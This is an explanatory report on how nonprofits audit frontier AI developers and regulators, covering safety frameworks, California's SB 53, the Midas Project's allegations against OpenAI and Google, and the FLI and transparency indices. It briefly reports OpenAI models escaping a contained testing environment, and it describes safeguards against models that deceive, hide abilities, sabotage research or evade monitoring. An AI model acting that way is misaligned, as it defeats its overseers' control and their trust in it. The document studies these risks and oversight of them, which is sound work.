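# Civil-society audits and investigations of frontier AI developers and their regulators

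## What civil-society audits of AI developers and regulators are

Civil-society audits of AI developers and regulators are checks by outside groups, mostly nonprofits, on the companies that build the most advanced AI systems and on the public bodies that oversee those companies. These groups have no legal power, so they cannot subpoena an email or hold back a product launch. They rely on what they can read or test, and on what employees or the companies agree to tell them. They publish their findings in the hope that somebody with more power will act.

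*Frontier developers* are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The cutoff for "frontier" is partly a matter of choice. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Lawmakers tend to prefer criteria that are easier to measure, such as computing power or money. An Illinois audit law, SB 315, will apply from 2028 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An *overseer* is a public body that regulates frontier developers, tests their models or can take them to court.

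### Audits, investigations and evaluations

An *audit* checks an organisation's conduct or claims against a stated standard. An *investigation* examines what happened or who was responsible, and it can begin with a suspicion alone. An *evaluation* is a measurement, in this field usually a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave.

Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Running that test is an evaluation, and checking that the company ran it before release, as promised, is an audit. If the company skipped the test, finding out who decided that and why is an investigation.

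Many people use these words differently. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk that drew on a review of probably hundreds of assessment efforts, Bogen warned that policymakers sometimes take "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), "auditing" and "evaluation" to be synonyms and sometimes quite separate activities. She worries that a law can require an "audit" without specifying what the auditor must look for, which lets a company satisfy it with a checkbox. New York City's Local Law 144 is more specific, requiring independent audits of automated hiring tools on one measure of bias. Bogen argued that this makes it easy to compare employers' tools but does little to uncover a form of discrimination nobody thought to measure.

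Brundage and colleagues use "audit" much more strictly. They reserve "frontier AI auditing" for rigorous outside work with "deep, secure access to non-public information". In January 2026 they wrote that it did not yet exist, although they also counted one recent outside review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. By that test, most of what advocacy groups publish is not auditing. The looser sense suits civil society better, since outside groups seldom get such access, but it means readers can't tell from the word "audit" how much the auditor was able to see.

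An audit of whether a company follows its own rules doesn't show whether those rules are strict enough, so a company that writes itself an easy rule will pass an honest audit. Gallagher makes this point in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* against people who treat independent auditing as the whole answer. Brundage and colleagues partly concede it. They write that verifying a trivial claim is worth little, so auditors should also measure companies against the law and the industry's best practice. But somebody has to decide what best practice is, and AI has no long-settled body of rules to borrow from.

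### What developers publish about themselves

These audits constantly refer to two kinds of company document. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangers it measures in its models and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google and xAI have their own. The logic is "if-then": if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, the company must put a certain safeguard in place or stop. A *system card* is the document a developer publishes alongside a new model to report the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. Outsiders look there for signs that the company kept the promises in its framework.

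System cards vary in how much detail they include about outside testing. Brundage and colleagues found that developers often mention outside testers only in general terms, without explaining how the testing worked, and that some never name the testers. An outsider who wants to follow up may not know whom to ask.

Safety frameworks became an industry norm through the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments. As Gallagher describes it, the major US developers promised world leaders that they would maintain and follow safety frameworks with tiered risk thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, so the summit made their existing company policies public pledges. For others, it set a deadline of early 2025. xAI met the deadline with a draft that was mostly placeholders and published a fuller version six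 months late. The Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.ai, also signed, but two years later the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recorded that it still had no published framework.

The Seoul commitments include no penalty for a company that breaks them. Some later laws, including California's SB 53, require large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

### Who does the checking

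Bogen places assessments on a scale of independence, which helps show who is checking whom. The least independent kind is *self-assessment*, in which the people who built the model test it and write up the result. They know the system better than anyone and can catch a problem early enough to fix it, but they work for a company that wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, and point to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning of what can happen when regulators leave too much certification to the manufacturer.

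*Paid outside assessment* is the middle category. The company hires an outside firm, which brings a new perspective and some independence, but the contract may limit what the firm can publish and when. The firm also wants to be hired again. Finance has used this arrangement for decades, and the collapses of Enron and Wirecard are the usual examples of how an auditor that depends on a few large clients can miss or ignore a great deal.

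At the high end, *independent scrutiny* is done by people who have no contract with the company and often have a somewhat adversarial attitude towards it. They can publish what they like. Their main limitation is lack of access, and the most independent assessor may be unable to confirm even that the data they have is accurate. More independence tends to mean less access, so much of the skill in this work is in getting more of one without giving up too much of the other.

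Some outside evaluators take no fee but still depend on the developer for permission to test its next model. Brundage and colleagues think this may implicitly pressure them to soften or omit findings. An unpaid evaluator with privileged access belongs somewhere between the hired firm and the outsider, and exactly where depends on terms that the public rarely sees.

### Watchdogs, raters and evaluators

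A handful of organisations do most of the work that attracts attention.

- The Midas Project is a watchdog nonprofit that monitors AI companies. It keeps a public dashboard, Watchtower, of changes to their safety policies and apparent violations.
- The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies in Washington and the US states. The Tech Oversight Project's *About Us* lists research, rapid response and "aggressive media tactics" as its methods.
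- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit that wants to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Twice a year it publishes a report card on AI companies.
- METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them.
- Apollo Research tests models mainly for deception and scheming, that is, for the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend.
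- Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds software for testing and monitoring AI systems.
- The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes independent auditing. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026.

The Midas Project, The Tech Oversight Project and FLI are advocacy groups that campaign for particular laws or corporate behaviour. METR, Apollo and Transluce are research and testing organisations. AVERI falls between the two groups. Brundage told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that it was a think tank with no interest in conducting audits itself. MINT Research reported that by August AVERI had nonetheless taken part in an evaluation pilot with Google DeepMind, and had also endorsed the Illinois audit law.

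That sorting works as a first guess, but some organisations don't fit it neatly. FLI's report card gives companies credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI itself, that called for a halt to the development of superintelligence. A company's grade therefore depends, in small part, on whether it agrees with FLI's politics. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), so the label "nonprofit evaluator" no longer fits it. Developers have used Transluce's tools to align their own models, according to its *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, and governments use them too.

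Civil-society groups differ in what funding they accept. The Midas Project turns down money from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses a significant amount of free model access from those companies. Kahn reported that AVERI has taken donations from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers, and from an AI insurance company that writes its own standards and would like auditors to check compliance with them. The Tech Oversight Project has previously run one-off projects with DuckDuckGo and Proton, smaller firms that compete with Google. These ties don't prove bias, but they mean that calling a group "independent" is incomplete without saying whom it is independent of.

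An auditor's sources of funding matter even more when it examines an overseer. METR lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its funders and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. These ties may make it awkward for METR to examine either body, even if it is well placed to examine OpenAI.

### The overseers and their powers

US state attorneys general can investigate companies and sue them under consumer-protection law, and they also supervise charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware used that last power with OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. According to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, they extracted several concessions before the company restructured in October 2025, including that a nonprofit foundation stay in charge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, can compel companies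 to hand over documents and can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which could include a false claim about safety. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines.

The other two overseers are testing bodies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers and has no regulatory power over them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work on a larger scale, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and also relies on developers' consent. Brundage and colleagues report that both institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But other parts of government hold the power to stop a product. In June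 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Fable 5 model off the market under an export-control directive, according to the Future of Life Institute.

An investigator has to ask different questions about the two groups. An attorney general or the FTC has enforcement powers, so it is usually most useful to ask whether it has used them. For CAISI or UK AISI, it is more useful to ask how good the tests are, and whether an institute that needs the developers' cooperation can risk displeasing them.

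### Five kinds of evidence

Investigations of frontier developers differ most in the evidence they use. The table shows which kind of evidence a group needs, depending on what it wants to prove.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | That a company broke, changed or dropped a public promise | What the company did but never wrote up |
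| Comparative scores | Which companies commit to and disclose more, and who has slipped | That the top scorer is safe |
| Tests of released models | That a model did a particular thing under stated conditions | That a model is harmless, or how unreleased models behave |
| Insiders and records | Who knew what, and who made a decision | What the missing records contain, or what a model can do |
| Negotiated inside access | Whether particular non-public claims hold up | That the company showed the assessor everything |

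Published documents are the easiest place to start, because anyone can compare a company's framework with its system card. The Midas Project does roughly this for its dashboard. The company can also check the quotations, so disputes tend to be about interpretation rather than facts.

Comparative scores apply that reading to a whole industry. For the summer 2026 edition of its scores, the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies using 37 indicators as a guide. The experts relied on public material and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. A ranking is easy to report and hard for a company to ignore, but experts can only grade what they can see, so a company that does careful work without publishing it may look worse than it is.

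Anyone with an account and some skill can test a released model without permission. Unlike the other methods, these tests produce a demonstration that others can try to repeat. However, a test shows only the failures the tester managed to provoke. Brundage and colleagues describe the worst behaviour a tester finds as a lower bound, since the system may be capable of much worse. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally, or offers to selected customers with fewer guardrails.

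Investigators need testimony and documents to establish a developer's motives and decisions. *The OpenAI Files*, which The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project released in June 2025, gathered hundreds of sources on OpenAI's leadership and its plan to restructure. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) used the launch to urge lawmakers and regulators to be warier of the company. Such work depends on who is willing to talk and what records they kept, and people who left a company on bad terms may know the most about it but also be the least neutral.

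Audits go deepest when the auditor negotiates access to the inside of a company. METR's *Why donate?* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Some evaluators now want to go further and place embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company for an agreed period. Because inside access is negotiated, the company has a say in the terms. Even when a company shares generously, the assessor faces what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem, which is that an assessor can verify every document provided and still not know whether the company withheld another. They propose four levels of assurance to describe how far an audit has overcome this problem. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged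 the top two levels not yet feasible.

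## Checking a developer against its own published commitments

The easiest commitment to check is a promise to publish something. The sixteen Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. The Midas Project (2025) reviewed all sixteen companies after the deadline and reported that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled all of the commitment's components. Anthropic got the top grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The figure of ten counts a company that missed one component the same as a company that published nothing. It was also out of date by December, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, including Meta and xAI but not Mistral.

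A company can break its own policy, and outsiders find that harder to detect than the lack of a policy. Since January 2026, breaking one can have legal consequences in California.

### California's duty to publish a framework and follow it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Such a company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards under SB 53.

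The law addresses "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

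SB 53 also requires companies to publish material that an investigator can use. When a company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. The summary can appear in a system card. When a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. The law also prohibits companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

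Only California's Attorney General can sue over a breach. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public can report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but that term covers events such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. A missing safeguard or an unpublished assessment would not normally qualify.

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists several concessions, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier version that would have required annual third-party audits, from 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The enacted law does not require these audits, so California has no one appointed to check frameworks. It relies on the Attorney General's staff,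 on certain employees whom SB 53 protects when they report violations, and on outsiders who read the documents.

### The procedure and how it fails

The investigator first chooses a clause that the company could visibly break. A good clause specifies an event and what the company will do when it happens, ideally with a number. In its August 2025 framework, for example, xAI committed not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. OpenAI's promise in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to implement "appropriate safety mitigations" is almost impossible for an outsider to test, because OpenAI decides what is appropriate. A common mistake is to pick a firm-sounding sentence and overlook a qualification several pages away, so the investigator also has to read the definitions and the scope section.

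Next, the investigator archives a dated copy of every version of the policy, because a release should fairly be compared with the text in force that day. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders without a change log cannot easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation. An archive shows what changed but not why. SB 53's justification requirement helps, but developers have 30 days to publish a change, so the public copy may lag behind the one the company is using.

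The third step is to identify an event that triggers the clause. The strongest trigger is the company's own risk rating or benchmark score, which the company can hardly dispute, though it can still dispute whether the clause applies. A week after xAI published its 50% limit, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. Gallagher reports that xAI justified this by saying the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. He replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater when a model works as an agent. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. SB 53 was not yet in force when xAI released the coding model, so the release was at most a broken promise.

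The investigator then compares the clause with the system card, safeguard by safeguard. A gap in the card shows only that the company did not publish something, since it may have run the test and left out the result. SB 53 allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security, provided the company describes the kind of information it removed and why. Companies also send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state confidentially. It is therefore safer to report that the company has not published an assessment than that it did not do one.

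Before publishing, the investigator asks the company how it reads the clause. For example, the Midas Project questioned Google about Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which Google updated on 12 February 2026. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, an abstract-reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new ones, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had conducted additional safety evaluations. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model. This is still an inference,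 but it would be much weaker without Google's answer on record.

Companies often give a less useful answer, such as a general statement about taking safety seriously, or they don't answer. Asking a question also alerts the company, so the investigator should complete the archive first.

A published finding should put the clause, its date, the passage from the card and the company's reply side by side, so that readers can draw their own conclusions. The danger at this stage is overstating the finding. Fortune revised its story on the Midas Project's first allegation under SB 53 the day it was published, moving OpenAI's denial higher and changing the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

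The last step is to file a complaint with whoever can enforce the commitment, which under SB 53 is the Attorney General. The complainant may never learn the outcome. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a clause

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had not yet written a separate document for SB 53, so the Midas Project treated this framework as the one OpenAI had to follow under that law.

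The disputed clause concerns safeguards against a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developer, hides its abilities or sabotages research. The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring these safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and alleges that OpenAI deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

OpenAI had already addressed this in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In the introduction, OpenAI says that the High rating is "activating the associated safeguards". In a much later note, it concedes that the framework's wording "is ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a High-cyber model needs the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI says it meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had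 not demonstrated this ability in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed the result, so under OpenAI's reading of the framework, the company did not break its commitment.

OpenAI's version has a sensible rationale. A model that can hack but can't sustain a plan is less likely to copy itself out of the company or sabotage its research. But OpenAI announced the narrower meaning only when it released the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that backed SB 53, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

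Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its defence depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and there is little evidence for that. OpenAI admits in the card that it has no robust tests for this ability. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule the capability out, but it applied a different standard to autonomy, where it was satisfied with having no evidence of the capability. OpenAI also describes cyber results in the card "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" and reports that the US testing institute CAISI saw the model keep making progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous task completion.

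OpenAI did have some protection in place. It had monitored its staff's coding agents for five months, and it believed the results pointed to a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not stop harm as it happened, and OpenAI wrote that it would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment. If the clause did apply, OpenAI's own description suggests that the monitoring did not satisfy it.

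The Midas Project has the better argument on the text, because OpenAI conceded that the wording could support that reading. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI violated SB 53. The law's good-faith exemption covers misleading statements, and nothing in its text extends the exemption to a company that fails to follow its framework. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a contained testing environment, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards.

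### Three releases without risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53. The document covers four categories of risk: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines tiers from 1 to 3 for three of the four. A model at Tier 3 for loss of control, for example, would outperform the best human experts on most complex projects and could act so stealthily that monitoring could not reliably rule out an escape from human control.

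OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the system cards gives a tier for any category. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times. It emphasizes loss of control because OpenAI did assess these models under the older Preparedness Framework, but that framework has no category of that name.

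OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* as an explanation of how its practices align with specific regulations. When it announced the newer framework in May, it had similarly said that the document applied relevant parts of the older approach to its legal obligations.

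The wording supports arguments on both sides. The Midas Project can cite an unqualified sentence on how OpenAI decides whether to accept a remaining risk: "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI also promises to publish details of its assessments in system cards or other reports at launch, though it never expressly promises to publish a tier. In its defence, OpenAI could cite an earlier passage where it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and another where it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory".

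The allegation is much stronger in some categories than in others. For cyber offense, the missing tier may be mostly a difference in labeling. OpenAI's description of Tier 2 closely matches its definition of High under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also published a cyber rating of "Critical", the highest level, for Astra. For harmful manipulation, the framework has no table of tiers, and SB 53 does not list manipulation among its catastrophic risks.

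OpenAI has the most to explain about loss of control. SB 53 expressly covers models that evade control, and OpenAI writes in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of such harm. If it made those estimates for the three releases, the law required it to publish a summary of the results. If it didn't, it seems to have departed from its framework. OpenAI could answer that the results appear in its cards under another heading. For instance, it rated GPT-5.3-Codex for AI self-improvement, the one part of the loss-of-control tiers it does not call exploratory. It would still have to account for deception and evasion of monitoring. A complaint about loss of control alone would be harder to dismiss than one about all four categories.

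If a court found one violation per release and imposed the maximum penalty each time, OpenAI would owe $3 million. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's chief financial officer put annualized revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, or $3 million in less than 80 minutes. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported a figure near $70 billion in September 2026. At that rate, $3 million would take less than 25 minutes. SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. If a court counted all four categories separately for each release, the total would be $12 million, still very little for OpenAI. A ruling on what following a framework means would be more valuable to a watchdog than the penalty, since no earlier case under SB 53 has settled that question.

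### Whether weak rules defeat the method

Anthropic is the best test case for the objection that a company can pass this kind of audit by promising very little. Gallagher judged its Responsible Scaling Policy to be the strongest safety commitment any frontier developer had made, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. An auditor would probably have to conclude that Anthropic had followed it.

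Anthropic then rewrote the voluntary policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the core commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers behind the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pause commitments.

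The objection holds for compliance checks, but an investigator who has archived the old versions can still report that the rule got weaker. The Midas Project treats changes as findings in their own right on its Watchtower dashboard, which let it criticise Anthropic without alleging that the company had broken a rule. The 30-day justification duty helps less here because it applies to the framework a company adopts for SB 53, not to a voluntary policy it keeps alongside. The ban on misleading statements is broader and covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in general, so a company that misdescribed its voluntary safeguards might still be breaking the law.

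A strict rule that would halt a product causes a different problem for auditors, because it gives the company a reason to conclude that the product hasn't triggered the rule. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. An auditor should therefore examine most closely the tests behind a claim that a model stayed below a threshold, as OpenAI claimed for autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

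Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards is arguably a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that technologists should lead instead. xAI's threshold gives his argument some support. If a legislature had written "no more than 50% on MASK" into law, it would have tied developers to one benchmark and an arbitrary cutoff, and might have struggled to update either. Gallagher agrees that policymakers shouldn't write the technical standards, but objects to leaving the job to the companies that have to meet them.

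Financial accounting offers a middle course between the two. In the United States, a nonprofit body of experts writes the accounting standards for public companies, and a federal regulator oversees that body. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out the technical methods. Nobody has built that system yet. In March 2026 the White House instead recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so if Congress followed that advice, investigators could again be checking commitments that no one can enforce.

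## Scoring and ranking developers

Journalists and lawmakers usually want to know how a company that broke a promise compares with its rivals, so some groups turn many findings into a score, as the Midas Project did when it graded the Seoul signatories. An *index* is a regularly updated set of scores based on much the same questions for every company.

### From a broad idea to a number

An index divides a broad concept, such as "safety" or "transparency", into *indicators*, which are questions narrow enough that two people reading the same documents should give the same answer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored sixteen companies on eight commitments made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, using 30 yes-or-no indicators. Some of the commitments were too vague to score without interpretation.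 For example, companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. The researchers had to decide that this meant naming such a team and showing that it had resources or authority, a standard that only Google and Inflection met.

The next step is to gather evidence. Wang and colleagues accepted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. This is fair in the sense that each company controls its own score. But the companies had promised public reporting in only one of the eight commitments, so a company could score zero for a promise it had kept but not written about.

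Software can help researchers find the information they score. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores companies on how much they disclose. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ran an AI agent alongside human researchers on six companies that had not sent in reports. On average the agent found extra information on 13 of 100 indicators per company and missed information on 8. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check its work. The agent ran on Claude 4, which is made by Anthropic, one of the six companies.

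Many raters also survey companies about practices that the companies don't publish. Raters can rarely verify the answers, and they have to decide how to treat a company that doesn't reply.

In the White House study, two authors separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The full team settled the rest by discussion. Companies received about half the available points, so two people guessing at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The scorers did much better than that, but the scores still depended a good deal on interpretation.

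OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13.3%, or four. Apple had signed a year later than OpenAI, only five months before the cutoff. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Eleven of the sixteen got zero. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies.)

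Two scoring decisions show that a percentage like OpenAI's can be a poor measure of how many promises a company kept. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. They disclosed both decisions, but the ranking alone doesn't show them.

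A careful rater shows each company its draft score before publication. When Wan and colleagues did this, companies clarified or corrected their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Without this step, the published scores would have contained many mistakes, but it favours companies that can spare staff to contest their scores.

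### How weights decide a ranking

A rater also has to decide how much each part of the score counts. In an invented example, two companies, Alder and Birch, receive marks out of 10 for testing and for disclosure.

| Invented company | Testing | Disclosure | Score with equal weights | Score if testing counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 8 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Birch | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

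Birch ranks first when all parts are weighted equally, but Alder ranks first if testing counts for 70% of the score. The order switches when the weight on testing passes four-sevenths, or about 57%, even though neither company has changed what it does. A rater can address this by publishing the scores for each part and the range of weights over which the ranking holds. A company that leads on every part ranks first under any weights.

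A score depends on how its indicators are weighted, even if the raters never discuss weights. Wang and colleagues counted every indicator equally, but they had drawn seven indicators from the commitment on public reporting and two from the one on rewards for finding flaws, so public reporting counted three and a half times as much as rewards.

In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) weights six domains equally, although they contain between four and ten indicators each. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Within a domain, each expert decides what matters most and gives a single grade. This lets experts use their judgment, but readers can't recalculate the result without an indicator they think is unfair. FLI also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of an A and an F. Wang and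 colleagues, by contrast, published every score with its justification.

### A year of the AI Safety Index

The six domains are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Experts grade companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) averages the grades on the US scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The table compares FLI's results for summer 2025 and summer 2026.

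| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.87) | No |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) | No |
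| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

Six of the seven companies that FLI graded in both summers improved, most of them slightly. But since the winter edition published between them, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have each dropped a grade or more, and only Meta has risen. Whether the industry appears to be getting better or worse therefore depends on which edition is used as the baseline.

The small gaps between companies' scores mean little. Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-. Z.ai ranks just above Alibaba Cloud, by 0.01, even though Alibaba's letter grades match Z.ai's in five domains and are higher in the sixth. Z.ai's lead must come from decimals that the letter grades don't show.

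Changes within a domain are also hard to interpret, because FLI changed some of the questions and some of the graders. OpenAI fell from B to C on current harms, but FLI had dropped two tests of resistance to attack from that domain and added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Only four of the six experts from summer 2025 were still on the panel a year later. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C to B- while the company abandoned its core pause commitment, which one reviewer thought had undermined frameworks across the industry. Z.ai and DeepSeek fell from D+ to F on governance. Reviewers disagreed about the companies with little to assess in that domain, and some pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers.

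Missing the survey explains only part of the fall in xAI's score. This was the first survey xAI had missed since the first edition, and answering is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, where its grade fell from C+ to D. But its grade for current harms also fell, from D+ to F, and there reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors, a problem that better disclosure would not have fixed.

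FLI says it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The 2025 edition added a warning about China, where companies rely less on voluntary self-governance because the state already regulates advanced AI. FLI now briefs its graders on Chinese law, which may help them interpret a missing document, but they still lack the evidence it would have contained.

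The raters' own politics are another concern. Axios pointed out that FLI has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its graders share its concerns. Sneha Revanur, who sat on both summer panels, founded and runs Encode, which backed SB 53. FLI says it chose graders without conflicts of interest, which is plausible if that means financial ties. But companies are also graded on their stance towards AI regulation, and an advocate is hardly a neutral judge of that. Academic raters can have ties too. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead authors of the transparency index, took a job at Google in October 2025. His co-authors say they had finalised the scores by then and he had no further involvement.

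Mistral told Axios that FLI's approach penalises companies that release their model weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This objection is partly valid for indicators that assume the developer controls how people use its model. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul.

### Trends when the method changes

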